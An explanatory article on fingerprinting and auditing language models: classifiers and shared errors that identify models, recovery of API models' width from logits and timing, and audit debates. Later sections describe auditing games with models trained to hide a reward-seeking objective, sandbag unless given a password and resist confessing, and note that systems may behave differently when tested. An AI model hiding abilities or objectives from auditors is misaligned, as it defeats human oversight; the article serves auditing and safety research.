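An equality test checks one candidate model at a time, while a classifier trained on answers from many models picks the most likely one. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) trained a classifier that recognizes 42 model versions from their answers to eight questions, with over 95% accuracy. They built it for security testing, since an attacker who knows which model an application uses can prepare an attack using a copy of that model.

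A good question for this purpose gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model when the system prompt, temperature or search tool changes. Questions about the model itself, such as the size of its training set, work well. The answers are often invented, but they tend to be specific to each version, so a false answer can still identify the model.

The 95% accuracy applies only to models on the list. The basic classifier has to choose one of the 42, so it is wrong about every other model. If a third of the applications tested used other models, its accuracy would fall to about 63%. A second version stores a numerical signature for each model, so testers can add new models, but it can name only those whose answers somebody has already collected. Pasquini and colleagues ran their tests on simulated applications, not on other companies' products.

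Answers to ordinary questions can also show which service wrote them. For the study that combined gift ideas with business questions, Żatuchin trained a classifier to tell which of five services had written a single answer, using only its first 800 characters. It was right 97.84% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always naming the most common service. The classifier relied more on the layout of the answers than on their content. Masking brand names and other capitalised words barely changed its accuracy (97.72%), and 24 measures of formatting alone were enough for 95.79%.

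Brand profiles had reversed between subjects, but this signal mostly carried over, with an average accuracy of 89.92% across the services. It failed when the collection method changed. In one group of questions, every service had web search on and many prompts asked for sources. When Żatuchin left that group out of the training data, the classifier recognized none of the group's 120 Grok answers. Some of the other Grok answers may also have come from a different version. A company can change the layout of its answers with one line in a system prompt, so a classifier that depends on layout needs frequent retraining.

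When a model doesn't get a question right, it has either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Li, who estimated model sizes from obscure facts, suggests that the share of wrong answers among these responses is another sign of a model's maker. On the hardest questions, that share averaged 11% for Claude models and was between 89 and 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models. But it was 98 to 99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and 3 to 4% for the small GPT-5 models, so a tester who relied on it might assign OpenAI's models to two different companies.

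### Shared mistakes

Two models may be related because one is a further-trained version of the other or learned from its outputs. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, those from the same family generally gave more similar answers than those of the same size. There were exceptions, including two generations of GPT that were far apart.

Wrong answers can be more revealing than general similarity. If two pupils both write that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911, they probably both know the date. If both write 1914, the teacher may suspect copying. Li applies this idea to the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 of the knowledge test:

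hallucination similarity = questions on which both models give the same wrong answer / questions on which both give a wrong answer

Li doesn't count refusals as wrong answers. Li takes a similarity of 0.30 or more as a sign of shared weights with little or no further training, provided that the models' correct answers also overlap heavily. A value from 0.10 to 0.30 suggests a common ancestor followed by more training, or imitation of one model by the other. If the value is below 0.10 and both models missed at least ten of the same questions, the pair looks no more alike than models from different companies. Li chose these thresholds by looking at the data. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.56, while pairs from different companies had a median of 0 and a mean of 0.02.

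The table gives five of Li's pairs, with 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Pair | Same wrong answer | Similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| GPT-5 and Grok-4 | 8 of 21 | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 69 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 of 33 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

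The first pair is a useful check because its history is known. According to Li, Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update, so the two models should share many mistakes, and they do. But one pair with nine shared misses is a small test for a method that sorts models into three groups.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Li considers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro likely to share a base, yet they agreed on only a tenth of the questions they both missed. If Li is right about them, later training or a different amount of reasoning can remove most of the evidence of a common origin. Each pair of successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored below 0.10. Li calls this consistent with separate training runs but accepts that a heavily modified base would look the same. The interval for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also extends well into the range for a common ancestor. Li asked each model the questions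 only once, so the data don't show how often a model would repeat its own mistakes.

### Did Grok-4 learn from GPT-5?

GPT-5 and Grok-4 come from rival companies, OpenAI and xAI, but their similarity of 0.38 is above Li's threshold for shared weights. With only 21 shared misses, the true similarity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.59, so it may be below the threshold.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. If unrelated models matched on 2% of their shared misses, the chance of eight or more matches in 21 would be about 4 in a billion. Such a result would be very surprising even among the roughly 14,000 pairs from different companies that Li compared.

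But 2% is an average, and some questions have a wrong answer that many models give. A founding year might be wrong on a popular website, for example, or a town might share its name with a better-known one. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that give the same "wrong" answer may both be right. Faulty questions probably make up a larger share of a strong model's misses, because it misses fewer of the good questions. Li dropped the doubtful questions from the size estimates but describes the similarity test as using all 400 questions in its two tiers. If six of the eight matches came from faulty questions, removing those questions would leave 2 matches in 15, or 0.13.

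If the matches are real mistakes, they have three main explanations. The models could share weights, which is improbable for these two companies. One could have learned from the other's outputs, or both from a third model's. Or both could have learned the same errors from the same web pages. The score is the same whichever model is named first, so it cannot show which model copied the other. Li considers the result worth following up but too weak to rule out an innocent explanation.

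Other matches in Li's data suggest that imitation can be indirect. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. It can hardly share weights with all four, and Li suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 0.30 with Grok-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several others. Li attributes these matches to developers' wide use of Llama 3.1 in 2024 to generate training text, which could have spread its mistakes to otherwise unrelated models.

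Correlated errors also make it less reliable to check one chatbot's answer with another. Suppose two models are both right on 40 obscure questions and both wrong on another 40. At the 2% rate for unrelated models, they would give the same wrong answer about once, so about 98% of the answers they agree on would be right. At the rate for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, they would give the same wrong answer about 22 times, and only 64% of the answers they agree on would be right.

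These figures apply to questions with many possible wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models that are both wrong will pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, and more often if one wrong option is more plausible than the others. Missing the same questions is even weaker evidence that two models are related.

### Models' statements about themselves

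Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that gave the wrong name or maker. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind as its maker, and Google's Gemma 1.1 7B gave its name as Jasper or GPT-3.

Other companies' models sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, likely because their training data contain a lot of text by and about ChatGPT, including statements such as "I am a language model trained by OpenAI". A model that calls itself GPT-4 may therefore have learned from GPT-4's outputs, or just from web pages that quote them. A company can also use the system prompt to give a model any name.

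Statements about architecture can be much more detailed without being better evidence. *Another Blueprint in the Wall* (Khadangi, September 2026) reported an experiment with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the same three prompts in ten separate sessions. The first described a performance review with children in the audience, one of whom asks, "what would you prefer to become architecturally?" It also told the model to be open about the limits of its current design. The second said that the child was a mathematics olympiad champion and wanted details, and the third asked for a full diagram in text characters.

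All six models produced similar designs, typically with an internal workspace that persists between steps, a variable amount of computation, several kinds of memory, specialist modules, a checking stage and a rule for when to stop. Some answers looked like engineering documents. One from GPT-6 Astra specified 128 working slots, four repeating blocks and a limit of 32 rounds.

The prompts asked for a design the model would prefer, so even a sincere and well-informed answer may not have described its existing design. Most of the components already appear in published research, and Khadangi notes that the models could have assembled the designs from it. The answers became more detailed from one prompt to the next, although the model had received no new information about its own construction.

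When Khadangi removed the children from the prompt, the designs became much more varied. The networks had not changed, so the difference must have come from the prompt. The size of the effect is uncertain because Khadangi judged the similarity of the designs qualitatively and gives no counts for the comparison without children. Khadangi also states that the experiment does not confirm any company's real architecture.

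### Naming an anonymous model

Companies sometimes test a new model anonymously on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. On March 11, 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared there. Many users thought it was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4, but a week later Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, announced that the model was its own (RTHK, *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'*, 2026).

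Hunter Alpha was an early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, from a team led by a former DeepSeek researcher, but the clues had seemed to fit DeepSeek. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, its profile listed a trillion parameters and room for a million tokens, much as the Chinese press expected of V4. The model described itself as Chinese and declined to name its developer. It gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Another large Chinese company could easily have released a model with the same features at that time. V4 was also unreleased, so nobody outside DeepSeek had a reference sample to compare with Hunter Alpha.

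Writing style and test scores can also suggest different origins for the same model. When the anonymous model Union Alpha appeared that September, some users thought it wrote like a GPT model, while others took it for one of Z.ai's GLM models because its test results were similar to theirs, according to 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！*.

Developers did better at identifying Ox Alpha, which appeared in August 2026, although opinion wavered. *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (Сизов, 2026) describes an article that first pointed to Z.ai and then, in an update, suggested Microsoft. Z.ai soon confirmed the model was its own and released it as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

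The case that Z.ai had made Ox Alpha had rested on comparisons with Z.ai's existing products. *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”*, by the Chinese journalist 张, lists five clues that one developer had collected. The most persuasive was that Ox Alpha and an earlier Z.ai model used exactly the same number of tokens for the same videos. Ox Alpha's division of text into tokens, an unusual error code and error messages in Chinese also matched. Only the fifth clue, its replies to certain sensitive questions, depended on the content of its answers.

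## What token probabilities and response times reveal about architecture

Token counts and error codes helped to identify Ox Alpha. Two other signals, the token probabilities that some services return with their text and the time a service takes to respond, can reveal facts about a network's architecture. In 2024, researchers used probabilities to find the exact width of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed all five figures.

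### From scores to probabilities

Logits are the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens before the software turns them into probabilities. (In the earlier formula for test results, the word had a related but narrower meaning, the log-odds of a correct answer.) Some APIs return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, usually for the chosen token and perhaps a few likely alternatives. Casper and colleagues call this grey-box access.

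At a temperature of 1, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token:

ln *pᵢ* = *zᵢ* − ln(sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all tokens *j*)

Log-probabilities show how far apart the logits are, but not their actual values. This doesn't matter much because, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains, subtracting the average from a complete list of log-probabilities gives the same result as subtracting the average from the logits.

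A tester who sees only text could estimate token probabilities by repeatedly asking the same question. But a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million answers, so the estimates for most of the vocabulary would be too rough to be useful.

### Counting dimensions

Just before it calculates the logits, the network has reduced everything it has read to a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the network's width, or hidden dimension, which its designers choose before training. The final layer multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed table of weights, *W*, with one row for each token:

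logits = *W* × hidden vector

The hidden vector changes with every prompt, but *W* stays the same. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In Meta's first LLaMA models, the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens and the width ranged from 4,096 to 8,192, so in the smallest model, 4,096 numbers determined all 32,000 logits.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. The table shows how it calculates each logit from a hidden vector (*a*, *b*), and the results for three prompts.

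| Token | Logit | Prompt 1: (3, 1) | Prompt 2: (1, 2) | Prompt 3: (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | *a* | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| blue | *b* | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| green | *a* + *b* | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| black | *a* − *b* | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| white | 2*a* + *b* | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A tester who knows only the three lists of logits can still work out the width. The second list is not a multiple of the first, so the width must be at least two. The third list is exactly the first minus the second, so it is not independent of them. Every later list will also be a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second, because any pair (*a*, *b*) is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the tester will never find more than two independent lists. If the width were three, the third list would almost certainly have been independent of the first two.

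Real networks round their calculations, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each additional dimension contributes to the data. The contributions drop sharply once the number of dimensions exceeds the network's width.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For five, the count of dimensions was within one of the documented width. For the smallest version of GPT-2, it was 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions. The method therefore measures the width a network uses, which can be slightly less than the width it was designed with.

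### The 2024 results

OpenAI's API at the time returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let developers add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score, for example to ban a word. A token with a large enough bias would appear among the top five, and researchers could then subtract the bias to get its original score relative to the others. By repeating this across tokens, they could build complete lists of these scores.

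With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five models that were on sale on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

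OpenAI confirmed that every width was exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures. The researchers also recovered the final-layer weights of ada and babbage, up to a transformation that no outsider can determine because earlier layers could cancel it out.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected almost 6,000 lists from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000, and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They concluded that the width was probably 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. About 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference between 4,096 and the measured count.

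That last step is a guess about what designers usually do. Babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two, and neither are two of the LLaMA widths. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measured range without any corrupted lists. OpenAI has not published the true figure.

Finlayson and colleagues then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many. They point out that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts. The estimate of 7 billion also assumes that OpenAI made the same choices as other companies, so it is weaker than the count of dimensions, which follows from how the network calculates its output.

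### What the APIs return in 2026

After Carlini's team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers now give at most the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer let users bias the logits.

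OpenAI's guidance on log-probabilities depends on the model and its settings. *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, still lists them as an optional output, with fields for alternative tokens. But *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave them out unless reasoning effort is set to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also still documents logit bias for its Chat Completions interface.

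Documentation does not always accurately describe what a service returns. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported getting up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but a server error from GPT-5.2 when requesting more than one.

Google has gone further and no longer returns log-probabilities from Gemini 3 models, according to a reply on its developer forum to J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. J_Kvt had asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and the reply said this was working as intended. Anthropic's interface for using OpenAI's software with Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities or a logit bias, and omits the field in which OpenAI reports its processing time, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

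Restrictions like these make the measurement much harder, but they may not prevent it. Ellis and colleagues estimated width using only the log-probability of each chosen token. They used strange prompts that made a model's next token very unpredictable, and sampled each prompt until many of the same tokens had appeared under all of them. This gave them part of the full table of log-probabilities, in which they could look for the drop. On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four.

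The method has an average error of 23%, which is poor compared with the exact results of 2024, and it costs far more. For models with billions of parameters, it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, compared with $1 for ada. Ellis and colleagues tested it on open models, so no company has confirmed a result for a closed one. It would not work on a service that returns no log-probabilities.

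Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a full ranking of the vocabulary by probability is enough to recover a model's final layer approximately, even without the probabilities themselves. A provider can prevent this by showing only the top of the ranking. A shorter ranking can still identify a model, although it took the top 2,481 tokens of one ranking to distinguish the open model Olmo 3 8B from its post-trained version.

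### What response times show

Users can measure how long any service takes to answer. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on defenses against timing leaks, divides this time into two parts: the time to first token, which is mostly spent waiting in a queue and processing the prompt, and the gaps between later tokens, which mostly depend on how fast the model generates text.

A network with more layers needs more computation to produce its first token. Ellis and colleagues used the time to first token to estimate the number of layers and parameters in open models with at least 3 billion parameters, with average errors of about 53%. Unknown hardware would add to the error for a closed service, so this method, like the estimates from factual knowledge, gives a rough size at best.

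Timing gives a much firmer answer when the question is whether a delay disappears rather than how long it is. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found an example while investigating a privacy problem. Many services use prompt caching, which means they save some of the work they do on a prompt and can reuse it to respond sooner when a later prompt starts with the same words.

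Whether a service can reuse calculations from an earlier prompt depends on the model's architecture. As a transformer processes a prompt, it calculates numbers called keys and values for each token in every layer. In a decoder-only transformer, each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If one prompt is "The quick brown fox jumps" and the next is "The quick brown fox runs", the keys and values for the first four words are identical, so the service can reuse them.

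In an encoder, the calculation for each token uses the whole prompt, including later words. Changing "jumps" to "runs" therefore changes the keys and values for "The", "quick", "brown" and "fox" in every layer after the first, so the saved work can't be reused for the new prompt. If prompts with the same beginning and different endings get faster responses, the model is not an encoder of this kind.

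Finding that a chat model is decoder-only would reveal little, because nearly all of them are. But companies use both decoder-only and other architectures for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for purposes such as search. OpenAI had published nothing about the architecture of its own embedding models.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested services from 17 providers. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters and compared response times for new prompts with those for prompts whose first 95% matched an earlier prompt. They took 250 measurements of each kind in random order. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one at least that large less than once in 100 million tests.

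"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" used response times to detect caching at eight providers, and one of the models affected was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Changing the end of a prompt changed the embedding, so the service was not just returning stored answers to similar prompts. The paper concludes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, assuming that it is a transformer at all. Without that assumption, the test shows only that the model processes text from beginning to end, because a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary, could also reuse saved work.

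A speed-up from caching indicates that a model is a decoder, but the lack of one doesn't rule a decoder out. Gu and colleagues found no speed-up for embedding models from Cohere, Google and Mistral. These models could be encoders, decoders without caching, or decoders with caching that the test failed to detect. The test failed in this way on DeepSeek's chat model, whose response times showed no significant difference even though DeepSeek's API reported that it was reusing saved work.

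The size of the speed-up also depends on the hardware. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports a much smaller gap on Nvidia's H100 chip than on the older A100.

In the same data, Gu and colleagues also found that when text-embedding-3-small responded quickly to a repeated prompt, the embedding it returned differed very slightly from the usual one. They hypothesize that OpenAI stored the saved computation at lower precision, but other details of the serving software might also explain the difference.

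At seven of the eight providers, customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle learn whether another had recently sent a particular prompt. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them, and OpenAI fixed the problem for its embedding model. Giving each customer a separate cache protects privacy but does not hide the architecture, because a tester can compare response times for two of their own prompts. To hide it, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay the faster responses.

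### How firm these conclusions are

A chatbot's low score on long texts can fit many designs, since the cause might be linear attention or might be its training. Token probabilities provide a different kind of evidence because training cannot remove the limit that width imposes on them. The toy model with a width of one could never produce two independent lists of logits, however long someone trained it. Likewise, no standard network with a width of 1,000 can produce 2,000 independent lists.

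This certainty depends on the network having a standard final layer and on the provider not altering the output. Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider could fake a larger width by adding extra weights and random noise to the final layer. They made the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 dimensions wide, though its documented width is 768. Some less common architectures also avoid the limit.

Even when the method works perfectly, it recovers only the final layer, so most of the network remains hidden. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, that layer has about 410 million weights, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to the other layers.

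These signals reveal even less about training. Two networks of the same width would give the same dimension count even if they were trained on entirely different texts and only one was trained with human feedback. A tester who repeats the measurement over time can detect some changes. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) explain that if the logits change but still fit the same final layer, the provider has changed either the hidden prompt or some other part of the network. If they no longer fit, the provider has changed the final layer, probably by further training. But in the 2026 ranking experiments, one training step on a single random document made every full ranking tested incompatible with the new version of a small model. A mismatch could therefore result from anything from one extra document to a completely new training run.

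## What wider access adds to an audit

An auditor with the company's training records could look up why a model's final layer had changed. Researchers and professional auditors disagree about whether an audit needs this access, partly because they disagree about what an audit is for.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that sending inputs and reading outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can miss failures that only unusual inputs set off, such as those caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

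Simple arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an auditor puts 3,000 questions to a chatbot, drawn at random from those users ask, and gets no harmful answers. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could still give almost 100,000 harmful answers daily. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their questions carefully.

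Outputs can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can train the system to pass it without fixing the flaw. A model's explanation of its own answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer. Black-box tests also give little help with repairs. The main remedy they offer is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

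An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to calculate which inputs will make the network fail, which is much faster than trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from calculating such inputs for an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the network on a few new examples to see whether a harmful ability that the company tried to remove comes back.

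Access to the weights may even provide evidence that a failure is absent, which a finite set of questions can't do without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. Auditors will rarely get such good evidence, because a capable model's internal activity probably reflects a user's politics whether or not the model tailors its answers to them.

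Documents and training data can show an auditor how a model was trained. The weights contain no readable record of training, and the paper's table of auditing techniques lists evaluations of data and methods as impossible with the weights alone. An auditor with the documents might learn that the people who rated the model's answers were an unrepresentative group, and then test for the biases such a group would introduce. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

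Companies worry that wider access would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Companies may also prefer less scrutiny. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

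### A professional auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, answered the objections to black-box auditing one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on O'Neil's blog, mathbabe. O'Neil argues that an audit has done its job when it shows that an algorithm treats Black patients badly, and that finding the faulty part is a job for engineers. In O'Neil's view, an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest, with a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix.

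The two sides largely agree about the facts on three of the five objections, all of which concern causes. O'Neil accepts that black-box methods can't separate a system's components, don't explain its decisions reliably and offer little help with repairs, but doesn't think an auditor should be doing those things. The other two objections concern harm to users, and there the two sides disagree about what output tests can find.

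O'Neil denies that auditors have to guess which inputs matter, because O'Neil's own audits use all the available historical data on how a system treated real people. These data are better evidence than invented questions, but they come from the companies, or from regulators who insist on them, which goes well beyond black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. A journalist or customer usually can't get them. They are also more useful for some systems, such as those that approve or reject loans, because an auditor can count past decisions by group. A chatbot released last week has almost no history, and its conversations aren't labeled as harmful or harmless.

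O'Neil argues that a system's underlying reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests. This is reasonable if the tests resemble real use and the company can't prepare the system for them. If a system behaves differently during testing, its test results are weak evidence of how it treats users.

Whichever side is right, an audit report should state what access the auditors had, as Casper and colleagues recommend. A finding of no problems means much less if the auditors spent a week questioning the system than if they spent a week examining its weights and training data.

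### Can auditors find what a model hides?

Researchers have tested auditors by training a model to have a secret flaw and asking the auditors to find it. In one auditing game, published in 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its training process in ways its makers didn't intend, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

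The game showed that auditors can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but a sample of one model and four teams is too small to establish how often. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 30% to 95%, and that interval applies only to this model. The game is even weaker evidence about the value of access. If one of the four teams failed by luck alone, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Teams also differ in skill, and none of them can play again once they know the answer.

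*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, detecting models that hide an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and monitoring the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5. The team wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

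Questioning failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model that really lacked the ability, unless they were given the password. The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. In this game, the extra access was more useful for restoring hidden abilities than for identifying the sandbaggers, though one team and a handful of models are too small a sample for a reliable success rate.

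AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the human auditors so that every investigation could start afresh. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

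The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Its success rate was highest, at 58.0%, with a tool that removed the formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model continued a piece of text. A second AI model supplied many varied openings. Without the second model, the tool was no better than chat, largely because the agent seldom used the tool.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best questioning tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to push a model toward honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because models started reporting faults they didn't have.

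Tools that examine a model's internals made a large difference in some cases. One model had a hidden skepticism about laws to regulate AI. Chat revealed it in 1 of 16 runs, and a tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable topics raised this to 8 of 16. But text continuation with the helper revealed it in 15 of 16.

On this benchmark, then, questioning beat looking inside. The result has limits that matter for commercial systems:

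- The best tools need control over the hidden formatting around a prompt, which a chat window doesn't give.
- Much of their advantage came from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.
- The main results come from one base model with narrow, deliberately trained flaws, and a more capable agent might make better use of the inside tools.

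The agent also had to identify only the behavior, not its cause, and none of the tools gave it the training data. Occasionally the outputs revealed something about training. One model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated other people normally. When the agent had it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the hidden behavior. These invented users were a clue to the training data obtained from text alone, but ordinary customers can't use the format that produced them.

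### What companies publish

An outsider who wants the documents can start with what the companies have made public, which isn't much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. This third edition, from December 2025, covers each company's main model as of May 2025. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

Some of that fall reflects a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers tightened others. But some of it reflects companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

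The table shows the share of indicators that companies satisfied in the four areas closest to design. "Data sources" covers how a company acquired its training data. "Data contents" covers the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it. "Model information" includes the model's size and architecture.

| Company and model | Data sources | Data contents | Computing | Model information |
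|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

Companies were somewhat more open about training methods. About half disclosed the stages of training and the purpose of each, though only IBM released code that would let others train and run its model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on the test questions.

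IBM's scores suggest that its rivals' secrecy is largely a choice. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits over training data and competition over computing power as reasons for it. The index measures only whether a company disclosed information, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the information is correct.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure, mostly to regulators and business customers. According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content since August 2025. That summary is the main source for outsiders. According to the European Commission, makers of the most advanced models must also notify it when they know they are developing one, and assess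 and reduce the serious risks.

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it if necessary (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

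The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the delay was being negotiated, explains that it doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare also cites a report that judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

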